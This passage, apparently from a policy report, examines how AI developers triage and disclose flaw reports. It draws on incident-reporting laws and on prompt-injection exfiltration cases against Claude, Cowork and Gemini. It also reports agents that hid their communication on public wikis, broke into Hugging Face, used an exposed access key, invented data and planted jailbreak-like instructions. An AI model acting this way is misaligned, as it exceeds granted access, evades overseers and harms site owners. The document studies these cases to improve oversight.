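| Digital Services Act, Article 16 (since February 2024) | Notice of specific illegal content | Timely decision, with no fixed number of days | The hosting service | Yes, the notice is the trigger |
| Take It Down Act (removal duty since May 2026) | Valid request about an intimate image | 48 hours | The covered platform | Yes, if the request comes from the person shown or their representative |
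| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk rules from December 2027 or August 2028) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days from awareness | National authority or AI Office | Yes, if it makes the provider aware of the incident |
| GPAI code (enforcement of the underlying law since August 2026) | Serious incident involving a leading general-purpose model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Yes, if it makes the company aware of its model's involvement |
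| SB 53 (since January 2026) | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police | Probably, if the company discovers the incident through it |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably not by itself, if the period starts with the company's determination |

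Article 73 and the code don't specify which employee has to be aware of an incident. Suppose a support agent reads a message saying that a user has died after following a chatbot's advice. A cautious lawyer would count the code's 10 days from that day. If the agent sends a standard reply and the legal department hears about the death three weeks later, the company has probably missed the deadline. Support agents therefore need to be able to recognize such messages and have a quick way to pass them to the legal department.

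A deadline that starts with the company's own determination puts less pressure on support staff. A developer could take two months to decide whether an email described a critical safety incident and still have 72 hours to report it. The rule has a sensible reason, since a company can't notify the state about every alarming email. Article 73 seems to handle the problem better by allowing an incomplete first report, so the authority gets a warning while the company is still checking the facts.

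### Shane Jones and DALL-E 3

Outsiders rarely see how a legal department responds to a safety concern. One exception is the case of Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft who made much of his correspondence public in 2024. Jones was an outsider to OpenAI, which had developed the image model he was worried about.

On December 1, 2023, Jones told his managers that he had found a way around some of the guardrails in DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model that Microsoft used in its own image tools. They told him to file a report in Microsoft's internal security incident system. He did, and the security staff closed the case the same day, according to a statement he gave to GeekWire. They said the problem did not seem to affect Microsoft's network or user accounts, and suggested that he submit feedback on OpenAI's website.

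Jones did so on December 9 and says he heard nothing back. On December 14, he posted a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3, and told his managers at Microsoft about it. Jones (2024) writes in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* that his manager soon told him Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete the post immediately and would email its reasons later. Jones deleted it. He says he never received the reasons and the lawyers never spoke to him, though he repeatedly asked for an explanation and offered to help fix the flaw.

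Microsoft responded that it had investigated and found that Jones's techniques did not bypass the safety filters in any of its image products. It said it had encouraged him to use OpenAI's reporting channels because his report concerned an OpenAI product, and that a senior product leader had also passed on his feedback. OpenAI said it had investigated immediately and found that the technique did not bypass its safety systems either. The companies dispute the seriousness of the flaw, but their statements are compatible with most of what Jones says about the process, since both could have tested the technique without telling him the result. Neither statement, as GeekWire quotes it, explains why Microsoft wanted the post deleted.

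The legal department may have had a good reason to want Jones's letter deleted. Jones had given OpenAI only five days to respond, which is very short for coordinated disclosure, and he was publicly criticizing his employer's business partner. But the letter did not describe how to bypass the guardrails, so deleting it did little to keep the technique from attackers.

In January 2024, Jones wrote to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general, shortly after fake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread online. A news report had linked the group where the images originated to a Microsoft image tool. Jones described this incident as the kind of abuse he had feared, though he did not show that anyone had used his technique to make the images.

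On March 6, he wrote to the FTC and to a committee of Microsoft's board. His main complaint by then was that Copilot Designer, one of Microsoft's image tools, produced harmful pictures without any bypass. For example, the prompt "car accident" produced an image of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car. The finding that his earlier technique did not work did not address this complaint.

In his letter to the board, Jones also wrote that messages to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI went to five employees. He said senders got no tracking number, and he knew of no promised response time. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product team. This is one employee's account of a system in early 2024, and Microsoft described its internal channels as "robust". But if he was right, the people who received reports about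 harmful images had no dependable way to reach the people who could prevent such images.

The FTC confirmed that it had received the whistleblower's letter but said nothing more (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). GZERO Media reported that Microsoft then began blocking some of the prompts that had produced offensive images, including "pro-choice".

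### Whether lawyers slow a company's learning

Jones's experience gives some support to the view that legal departments get in the way. By his account, the lawyers acted within hours to remove a public criticism and never took up his offer of technical help. Similarly, if lawyers restrict an analysis of a sycophantic chatbot to a few people to preserve privilege, the researchers training the next model may not learn why the last one was sycophantic.

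Microsoft's security staff were also an obstacle. They had closed the case almost two weeks before the legal department made its demand, apparently because the report did not concern the systems they monitored.

The opposing view is that companies often act only when a regulator or court is involved. Jones says he raised his concerns inside Microsoft for three months, but the company blocked the prompts only after he wrote to the FTC. CNBC published a story about his letters at the same time, so bad publicity may equally explain the change. OpenAI did not suspend the account of the man Doe had reported until the day before she sued. Neither case proves that legal pressure caused the response, but both companies could have acted earlier on a private report.

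Mandatory reporting could reduce the conflict between legal caution and learning from incidents. A company that follows the GPAI code must give the AI Office a root-cause analysis, so its lawyers can't tell engineers not to write one. The state laws help less because they cover so few events. Neither Jones's images nor the chatbot that encourages someone to stop taking medicine would come close to meeting their thresholds.

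Companies may still worry that an honest incident report will be used as evidence against them. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. Until companies see how authorities and courts treat the first reports, their lawyers will probably keep their reports as brief as the rules allow.

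## Triage: how a report is classified, passed on or closed

Someone has to triage every report, however it arrives. This means checking its scope, trying to reproduce the problem, rating its severity, finding someone who can fix it and looking for duplicates. Scope often comes first because an analyst can settle it by comparing the report with a list. An analyst can easily miss a serious finding at this step, because nobody tests a report after rejecting it as out of scope.

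### A report that Anthropic closed in an hour

On October 25, 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told Anthropic through HackerOne that an attacker could make Claude send them a user's private data. The attack worked if Claude had network access and the user asked it to summarize a document containing the attacker's hidden instructions. In Rehberger's demonstration, the attacker obtained the user's last chat. An attacker could also take files of up to 30 megabytes each.

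An hour later, Rehberger received a reply closing the report. According to his account in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, the reply called the issue "explicitly out of scope" and said it was a matter of model safety. He doesn't say whether an Anthropic employee or a HackerOne analyst made the decision.

Rehberger then published his findings. On October 30, he added that Anthropic had confirmed that this kind of data theft was in scope and that the report should have stayed open, and had blamed a "process hiccup." SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* also reports that Anthropic changed its position after he published.

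The rules at the time make the mistake fairly easy to understand. In the October 7, 2025 version, Anthropic accepted technical vulnerabilities such as misconfigurations but excluded adversarial testing of its models and "content issues with model prompts and responses". Rehberger's attack resembled adversarial testing because it started with hostile text that a model read. But it ended with private data in a stranger's account, which a misconfiguration can also cause. An analyst would close the report if they looked mainly at the technique but keep it open if they looked at the result.

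Rehberger argued that the issue he reported was a security matter: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." That distinction works for his report, but it is a poor general rule because someone who uses a stage play to get nerve-agent instructions is also an adversary, and companies usually treat jailbreaks as a safety matter. A better test is whether the attacker gained access to something that belongs to someone else.

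Rehberger's report could still have been passed on after it was labeled a "safety" issue. Anthropic told people in its policy to email safety issues to its mailbox for model behavior, but Rehberger doesn't mention anyone sending his report there. Anthropic also warned of the same danger in the feature's documentation, and told users they could report problems with the thumbs-down button. He could have reported the flaw through any of these routes, but Anthropic had promised to investigate and fix vulnerabilities only for reports under its disclosure policy.

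### What other companies do with a similar label

Google has also given a data leak a label other than "security", with a very different result. In April 2025, the security company Tenable (2025) reported that an attacker could extract a user's name, location and other personal details that Gemini had saved. Google classified the report as an "Abuse Risk" the next day. Three days later it filed a bug with the responsible product team, and two days after that paid a bounty. It also rolled back the vulnerable model.

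Google's abuse program had its own rewards and could send work to the product team, so a report could still reach that team if an analyst gave it the "wrong" label. At Anthropic, labeling Rehberger's report "safety" removed it from the only process it was in.

Microsoft seems to classify reports by whether an attacker crosses a security boundary. The engineer John Russell reported four problems in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, including ways to make it reveal its system prompt and run commands inside its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain those commands. TecnetOne says Microsoft dismissed the problems because they didn't meet its criteria for a vulnerability. HackingPassion, a security blog, quotes Microsoft as saying they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

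That same month, Microsoft fixed a flaw that let an attacker steal data from a person's Copilot account after a single click on a link. The security company Varonis had reported it on August 31, 2025, and the patch came out four and a half months later, on January 13, 2026, according to BeyondMachines. Both decisions fit Microsoft's published severity rules, since the attack Varonis reported exposed a victim's data and the problems Russell described don't seem to do so by themselves.

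OpenAI's rules let its safety and security bounty teams move a report from one program to the other, a safeguard against the kind of mistake that Anthropic made.

### Two reports that behave very differently in a test

An analyst who accepts a report will normally try to reproduce it. This works much better for some harms than for others, as two invented reports show. In one, a user says a chatbot encouraged them to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The chatbot gives such an answer once in every 10,000 conversations. In the other, a researcher says a hidden instruction can make an assistant send a private file to a stranger. The attack works 60% of the time.

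Suppose the analyst makes 20 attempts to reproduce each problem. The chance of seeing the harmful medical answer at least once is

1 − 0.9999²⁰ ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%.

The analyst will almost certainly fail to reproduce the answer and may reasonably conclude that the user was mistaken or the answer was a fluke. But if the chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, it will give about 10,000 such answers a day. The analyst would need to run about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

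The hijack should succeed in about 12 of 20 attempts, which would satisfy OpenAI's rule that such an attack must work at least half the time. But in about 13% of 20-attempt tests, the analyst would by chance see fewer than ten successes and could reject a hijack that meets the standard.

The number of people the hijack harms depends on how many encounter the hidden instruction. If 200 people a day open the attacker's document, about 120 of them lose a file. The harmful answer reaches more than 80 times as many people, though most of them presumably won't act on it. The analyst can learn from a test of 20 attempts whether the hijack is reliable, but not which problem does more damage.

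Real attacks can also be unreliable. Rehberger's attack worked on the first attempt, but Claude then refused for some time until he reworked it. If he had submitted the early version, an analyst might well have failed to reproduce a real leak. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says that Anthropic reports a success rate of about 1% for prompt injection even with its defenses. An analyst who tried an attack with that success rate 20 times would have an 18% chance of seeing it work at least once. An attacker who reached 10,000 people could still expect about 100 successes.

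The table applies the companies' published rules to the two invented reports. Most entries are inferences, because the companies rarely explain how they decide individual cases.

| Route | Harmful answer, once in 10,000 conversations | Hijack that works 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Security bounty | Out of scope as a content issue | In scope if the reporter shows that another person's data leaked |
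| OpenAI's safety bounty | Probably out of scope, because there is no discrete fix | In scope, and reliable enough to qualify |
| Anthropic's mailbox for model behavior | In scope, but staff may be unable to replicate it | Better suited to the security team, if someone forwards it |
| Feedback button | Useful if staff look for the same answer in many conversations | Of little use, because victims may not notice the theft |
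| Customer support | A reply to the user, and perhaps a referral to the safety team | A reply to the user, and perhaps a referral to the security team |
| Legal department | A possible incident report if someone is seriously harmed | A possible incident report if the breach is serious enough |

There are at least two good routes for reporting the hijack, but the only one for the harmful answer is the feedback button, which works only if enough people use it. If one in every 1,000 people who receive the answer presses thumbs-down, the company gets ten reports a day, or about 300 a month. Staff who searched those reports for the pattern could find it fairly easily, but an analyst who handled them one at a time might fail to reproduce any of them.

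### How severe is it?

CVSS suits the hijack but not the medical answer, which involves no attacker or breach. Anthropic's draft scale covers only jailbreaks, so it wouldn't help with either report.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) describes an open-source reporting system whose designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Academic researchers told them that sycophancy and subtle misinformation can look minor in one conversation but become severe across a society, so the designers added separate ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society. An analyst could rate one bad medical answer as moderate for most individuals but serious for society.

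Some programs effectively use prices as a severity scale. 0DIN, an AI bug bounty run by Mozilla, pays $100 for extracting a system prompt, $500 to $1,000 for getting a model to produce restricted content, $2,500 for escaping the sandbox in which a model runs code, and $15,000 for revealing a model's weights. Fixed prices speed up decisions and let researchers know in advance what a finding will earn. But they reflect the type of flaw more than how often it occurs, so they would be a poor guide to the severity of an answer that is rare but still reaches thousands of people.

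### Who can fix it?

Whoever triages a report also has to find someone who can fix the problem. To fix the one he reported, Rehberger suggested that Anthropic let Claude communicate only with the user's own account. Product engineers could make a change like that without retraining the model. A report about the medical answer would have to reach people who train the model or write its standing instructions.

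A company can also decide that the user should deal with the risk. Anthropic had advised users of the feature Rehberger tested to watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. The weakness of this advice became clearer in January 2026, when Anthropic released Cowork, an agent that can read and edit files on a user's computer and is aimed at people who aren't programmers.

Two days later, the security company PromptArmor showed that the flaw Rehberger had reported also affected Cowork. In the demonstration, a user gave the agent a folder of property documents and uploaded a file containing an attacker's hidden instructions. Cowork sent the attacker a loan document with financial details and partial Social Security numbers without asking the user for approval. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* says that Anthropic had "acknowledged but not remediated" the flaw.

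In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a short note on the demonstration, Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic had restricted where Cowork could send data, partly to prevent this kind of theft. The attack got around that restriction, so it is hard to describe the problem as just a model behaving badly.

Anthropic made users responsible for much of their own protection. It told them to avoid giving Cowork access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection, according to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026). But users would have little to notice if the instructions were hidden and the result looked normal. PromptArmor said it published the demonstration partly to help users recognize the actions Anthropic had warned about.

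Anthropic then said it planned to update the isolated environment in which Cowork runs (Apostol, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*). Rentier Digital's blog post *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files* says the company made a partial fix in mid-February, but this is weak evidence.

The Cowork demonstration came about eleven weeks after Anthropic admitted that Rehberger's report was in scope. Changing the label from "safety" to "security" kept the report from being dismissed, but Anthropic had not completely fixed the weakness when it released another product that shared it.

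Google took a firmer position on a report from FireTail, another security company. FireTail's Viktor Markopoulos found that Gemini obeyed instructions written in characters that people can't see, for example when it summarized an email. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google as saying that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (tricking a person into doing something harmful). TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Google therefore considered the attack the user's responsibility.

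Google's reasoning is consistent with its bounty rules, which reward attacks that change a victim's account or leak their data. If Gemini only displays a misleading summary, the attacker still has to get the user to act on it. But people use summaries to avoid reading the original, and even if they read it, they can't see the hidden text. BGR also reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the same attack, which suggests that developers can defend against it.

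The OECD's incident monitor, which logged Allan Brooks's case, also lists this one, under the title *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025). So a report that a company has closed can still count as an incident or a hazard elsewhere.

Sometimes the main result of a report is a warning to users. Under the bounty rules it adopted in May 2026, Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. A warning is reasonable when a feature is inherently risky and users can make an informed choice, but it is much less useful when, as with Cowork, most users couldn't recognize the danger they had been warned about.

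### Is it a duplicate?

Closing duplicate reports saves time, but duplicates are hard to recognize when the evidence is a model's output. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that reports with small differences in their prompts or outputs could flood a reporting system. They suggested software that compares the meaning of reports, because a search for identical text would miss a duplicate in which a stage play had been rewritten as a film script.

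A company should be careful about closing duplicate reports. More reports of the same hijack add little once engineers have confirmed it, but repeated reports of the same medical advice are evidence that the first wasn't a fluke. Staff could merge such reports into one case and record how many there were, along with the model version and date of each.

The Cowork demonstration was arguably a duplicate of Rehberger's report, since both involved the same flaw. But the demonstration showed the flaw in a new product, whose users were less likely to notice an attack and had been encouraged to let an agent organize their files. A good triage process would attach the new evidence to the old case and reconsider the flaw's severity.

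### A standard flaw report

Many of these decisions go badly because the analyst lacks information. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard flaw report to make AI flaws easier to submit, reproduce and triage. They also called for broader disclosure programs, with legal protection for researchers, and better ways to share reports among affected organizations. In their summary of the proposal, Longpre and Appel write that without these measures, many researchers don't report flaws at all or tell only one of several affected developers.

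The table shows the main fields in the proposed report, with entries for the invented medical case. The last column is an interpretation of how each field would help an analyst.

| Field | Example entry | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| System | The chatbot's model and version | Who can fix it, and whether it is a duplicate |
| Timestamps | The dates and times of the harmful answers | Whether an update caused the problem |
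| Description | The chatbot encourages users to stop taking prescribed medicine | Scope |
| Steps to reproduce | The full test conversations | Reproduction |
| Policies violated | The developer's rule on medical advice | Scope |
| Tags | Health, sycophancy, harm to users | Severity and ownership |
| Frequency | Four harmful answers in 40,000 test conversations | Reproduction and severity |

The frequency field helps most with the harmful answer. An analyst who reads "four in 40,000" knows that 20 attempts to reproduce the answer would prove nothing. Four events are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 4,000 and one in 37,000. That estimate is rough, but precise enough to justify a larger test by the company.

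The policy field could have helped Rehberger by letting him cite the part of Anthropic's rules that covered misconfigurations, which might have made it harder to close the report by pointing to a different part. The field helps less with a behavioral flaw if the developer has no written rule against the behavior.

Existing report forms vary widely. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, incident databases and security organizations. The shortest form, OpenAI's on Bugcrowd, had seven fields, and the longest, from the research organization MITRE, had 53. In most of the systems, the model's name was the only detail recorded in a standard way. Developers said they also needed the model's version, the reporter's location and the way the reporter had used the model, since the same model may behave differently on a company's own website and inside another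 firm's product.

Report recipients also wanted to know whether a reporter had published the flaw or was about to, because that affects how urgently they need to act. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google collected this information.

With FLARE-AI, the reporter doesn't have to guess which team a company would call "safety" or "security". They first answer three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
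- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

A "yes" to the last question stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. The other answers determine which further questions appear. Rehberger would presumably have answered "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, which would have classified his finding as a vulnerability. The medical answer would count as a hazard, or as an incident if someone had already been harmed.

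The completed report can then go to a company's security, privacy, safeguards or user support team, depending on the impacts the reporter selects. Routing reports this way is better than relying on one analyst's reading of a policy, though a reporter can also choose the wrong impact. FLARE-AI's designers have tested prototypes with security researchers and fixed problems the researchers found, but have left measuring the system's effect on triage speed and accuracy to future work.

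### Joint triage and its costs

A better form won't help if all of the company's programs reject the same report. Joint triage lets safety and security analysts review an unclear case together, or transfer it without making the reporter start again. OpenAI's arrangement allows at least the transfer. A colleague from the other team might have spotted the data leak in Rehberger's report within minutes. For this to work, analysts need the authority to hand over a report, and someone on the other team must have to accept or refuse it.

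A company could also have a single panel decide rewards for security and safety reports. Google took a step toward this in October 2025 by putting its AI security and abuse rules in one program. A single panel would remove a researcher's incentive to describe a finding as whichever type pays more, but it might be slower because its members would need to understand both software and model behavior. It also wouldn't help with a report that neither set of rules covers, such as the medical answer.

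All these remedies take staff time at companies that already receive large numbers of AI-written reports. Anthropic's disclosure policy had no mention of such reports in October 2025, but by February 23, 2026, it included the company's rule against them.

Companies want to reject reports quickly because testing every one takes a lot of time. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports a week, of which 20 are valid, and an analyst needs half an hour to test each one. Testing them all would take 500 hours, or the full working week of more than 12 people. If analysts first spend five minutes on each report and reject 800 of them, the total falls to about 183 hours, a saving of about 317. But if they wrongly reject two of the 20 valid reports, the company misses a tenth of the real problems.

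A second person could check the rejected reports that mention leaked data or physical harm. If there were 100 of these a week, checking each for five minutes would take just over eight hours, which seems worth spending to catch a mistake like the one Anthropic made.

Broader scope and easier forms would bring in more useful reports, but also more junk. Longer forms would reduce some of the junk, but would also deter many ordinary users. Recipients of reports generally told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted more detail, while submitters wanted fewer requirements. FLARE-AI compromises by requiring only six fields and offering up to 30. Its designers accept that some companies will still need to ask follow-up questions.

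Companies could also require different proof for different kinds of report. They can reasonably expect a researcher who claims to have found a hijack to show that it works. When a user reports dangerous medical advice, the company is much better placed than the user to run the 30,000 conversations.

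## Reports from affected organizations, outside evaluators and across several developers

A company can only triage the reports it receives, and some people harmed by its models have no obvious way to send one. The owner of the website with the deleted pages may not have an account with the model's developer or know which developer to write to. An outside evaluator has a contact at each company it works for, but one problem may affect several of them. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a pharmacy's app will probably complain to the pharmacy, even though another company trained the model.

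### Spam on a dormant wiki

In May 2026, AI agents began posting messages on DSEWiki, a wiki for German-speaking software developers. OpenAI had given the agents web research tasks, and they used the wiki to pass answers to one another, apparently because the tasks had a time limit. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the agents made roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

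The timeline below draws mainly on two blog posts, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) and *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 24 | Agents start posting on DSEWiki |
| June 2 | A human moderator notices the posts and cleans them up as spam |
| June 16–22 | Agents make about 13,000 edits while a moderator deletes pages |
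| June 21–22 | Visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses appear on the wiki, and the agents' activity stops |
| July 1–2 | Agents make one last flurry of edits |
| August 31 | OpenAI answers a letter from members of Congress without mentioning the wiki |
| September 4 | Four outside researchers publish their findings, and Reuters reports them |
| September 5 | OpenAI acknowledges that it had not publicly disclosed the episode |

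The moderator dealt with the posts three months before the public heard about them. Treating them as spam was reasonable, since old wikis attract a lot of spam and moderators usually delete it. There is no public record of anyone who ran the wiki contacting OpenAI, or of any OpenAI team answering a site operator about the posts.

A moderator who read the messages closely might have guessed their source, because the agents described themselves as OpenAI's, but would still have had trouble deciding where to report them. OpenAI's security team wants reports of flaws in OpenAI's products, and support agents expect a customer with an account. The abuse form is the closest fit because it accepts links to content, but the staff who read it presumably look for users who have broken the rules, and no user had told these agents to fill a wiki with messages.

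Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, points out that Reuters called the wiki a German website, which is right about its language but not its location. Cornelißen's headline places it in Graz, Austria, so a complaint to the German authorities might have gone to the wrong country.

The four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, found the messages while looking for stray AI agents after a more serious incident in July. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published the data.

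Other volunteers then found more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, was searching within hours. Agents also edited a high school teacher's chemistry wiki almost 30 times from May to July, according to Fortune (2026). A teacher who noticed the edits would have had little reason to suspect one of the world's largest AI companies. At Vanderbilt University, agents' requests left a user's access key in a log that anyone could read. The key's owner needed a warning more urgently than the university did, but the university might not have known who the owner was.

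### Who knew inside OpenAI

Mowshowitz concludes from the visits on June 21 and 22 that OpenAI knew about the wiki before its agents attacked another company in July. The timing makes this fairly likely, but an internet address doesn't show who visited or what they understood. An engineer could have stopped a misbehaving job without telling anyone responsible for safety or for contacting outsiders.

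Reuters, as quoted by Willison, cited two people who said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet. Four people said that attempts to widen an internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. Willison calls this denial quite narrow because it covers only the lawyers.

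Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* that OpenAI's public statement left out what the company had known and when it had learned of the episode. Giving dates could have settled part of the dispute. The company described the episode as misalignment, meaning that a model had failed to follow human intentions. It said that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behavior, and that it had treated misalignment largely as a research question.

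This label probably affected who heard about the wiki. Engineers handling a security breach normally have to find and warn the owners of the affected systems. Researchers who observe odd behavior in training are expected to understand it and perhaps publish a paper. If OpenAI filed the episode only as research, nobody may have been assigned to write to the wiki's moderator. Anthropic's "safety" label had much the same effect on Rehberger's report.

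On September 7, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when. OpenAI may have told a regulator before it told anyone who ran the site. After the July attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says OpenAI refused to answer their questions.

### Hugging Face and Wikimedia

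The July attack was on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and its investigators connected their models to the intrusion the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement on July 21. But Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, says that OpenAI didn't know until Hugging Face told it several weeks later. OpenAI's account is more convincing because the intrusion began only on about July 10, less than two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. In both accounts, Hugging Face detected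 the attack before OpenAI did.

OpenAI had missed an earlier warning from its own staff. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems and reaching the internet without permission. This was separate from the wiki. The people who responded to a related outage on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so they repaired the affected service and let testing resume. An outsider's email would have had to go through even more steps to reach them.

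Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. That is plausible but hard to establish. A public account in late June, two weeks before the attack, would have led people to ask what other agents were doing. Yet OpenAI already had evidence of agents communicating inside its own network and still restarted its tests. Telling the July 5 responders about both message boards might have done as much good as a public announcement, if they had the authority to keep the tests on hold.

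OpenAI has since said it is clarifying when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. Under the new rules, responders to the most severe automated alerts should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's account of the rules doesn't mention messages from affected organizations, but a similar rule could apply to them. If a site owner sends logs that plausibly show an OpenAI agent damaging the site, staff could pause the agent before settling who is responsible.

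Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, began its own investigation after the reports about stray agents and published the results on October 5. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that OpenAI agents had attempted edits to Wikipedia, some of them potentially malicious, and had tried and failed to misuse a public note-taking tool. They had also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one Wikimedia service in May. Wikimedia found no evidence that the agents had stolen its information or used its sites to coordinate.

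Wikimedia was concerned about how much effort it took to find all this. The foundation has security staff and many volunteer editors, and it noted that other sites may not have the resources to investigate. Greig doesn't report whether Wikimedia contacted OpenAI during its inquiry or which team would have answered. OpenAI did not respond to his publication's requests for comment.

Wikimedia asked AI companies to make their systems easy for nonprofit site owners to identify, and to let the owners choose how to interact with those systems. Easier identification would help owners report a system as well as block it. Search engine crawlers commonly include a name in each request and a link to a page about what they do. An AI company's network could add a similar label to every request an agent makes, along with a contact address and a task number. The site owner could then report the number,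 and the company's staff could use it to find the run without asking for the prompt, which the owner has never seen.

The label would have to come from equipment the agent can't alter, and it would miss traffic that travels through another company's network, as some traffic to DSEWiki did. It would still help the many site owners whose visitors don't try to hide.

### OpenAI's misalignment framework

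On September 16, OpenAI published the disclosure process it had promised after the wiki incident. OpenAI describes it as a way to track, investigate and disclose misalignment "at OpenAI". The company intends to publish cases soon after observing them, even if it has not fully explained or fixed the behavior.

The process starts inside the company, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it. They then put it on one of three tracks:

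- "Ready for disclosure" cases, which OpenAI will publish within six business days
- "Minor investigation" cases, which it will publish within 12 business days
- "Larger investigation" cases, generally complex ones involving third parties, which will take longer

OpenAI may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, but security, legal or responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. An employee who wants to disclose a case and is overruled can take it to senior leadership.

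The framework seems to offer outsiders no form, mailbox or promised reply. Wheatley describes it as a way for users to report misalignment, but Fried and Sabin's account makes that very unlikely, and OpenAI's own description covers what the company does with cases it has observed. An outsider's report can enter the process if an employee reads it and flags it. A support agent could therefore start an investigation in principle, but only if the agent knew the framework existed and recognized misalignment in a complaint about spam.

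In the wiki case, the deadline for publication would have depended on the track OpenAI chose. Suppose the moderator had written to OpenAI on June 2 and an employee had flagged the message that day. OpenAI would have published the case by June 10 if it was ready for disclosure, or by June 18 if it needed a minor investigation. The agents' most active week began on June 16. But the case involved a third party and was fairly complex, so OpenAI would probably have put it on the track without a fixed deadline.

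OpenAI has good reasons to take longer over these cases. It may need to check what its agents did on someone else's system, and publishing too early could direct attackers to a site that its owner hasn't repaired. But OpenAI can still warn the owner privately at once. A separate deadline for contacting affected parties, apart from the one for publication, would serve them better, because they may need to change passwords or restore pages long before the public needs a full explanation.

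OpenAI released six cases with the framework, and at least three involved outside services. In one, a model looking for income data tried to register on a California county's website with a disposable email address. When that failed, it tried an access key that someone had exposed online, and finally made up the numbers. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes another case, in which a model tried to upload data that had no web address so that it could cite its own copy. In a third, agents that were supposed to use only local files shared a workbook through a public hosting service.

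OpenAI says it observed the behavior in these reports over the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date one of the uploads to October 2025, about eleven months before publication. Both can be true if OpenAI found the upload long after it happened. The new deadlines would not shorten such a delay, because they depend on an employee noticing something.

Some of the other three cases took place entirely inside OpenAI. In one, an unreleased model included instructions resembling a jailbreak in 27 summaries that it wrote for its own later use. No outsider could have reported that, so an internal process is necessary. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company hoped its voluntary step would help inform shared standards and regulations.

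Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, argues that voluntary disclosure has limits and that the law should require companies to make such incidents public. The wiki lends his argument some support, because the right to appeal to senior leadership helps an employee whose manager is too cautious but does little if senior leaders want to keep the matter quiet, as anonymous employees alleged in September. Even a legal duty would need careful wording because, as Constantin notes, misalignment can occur without a security incident or measurable harm, and reports under the EU's code go to authorities, not the public.

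### One testing problem at four developers

Outside evaluators can usually reach a company much more easily. The developer has hired them or given them access, so they presumably have a named contact and don't need a public form. They run into difficulty when a finding concerns several clients.

In May 2026, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real systems during tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking abilities. Irregular told the developers in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the four then made separate announcements over seven weeks, with Google last. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had inadvertently broken into three companies' systems.

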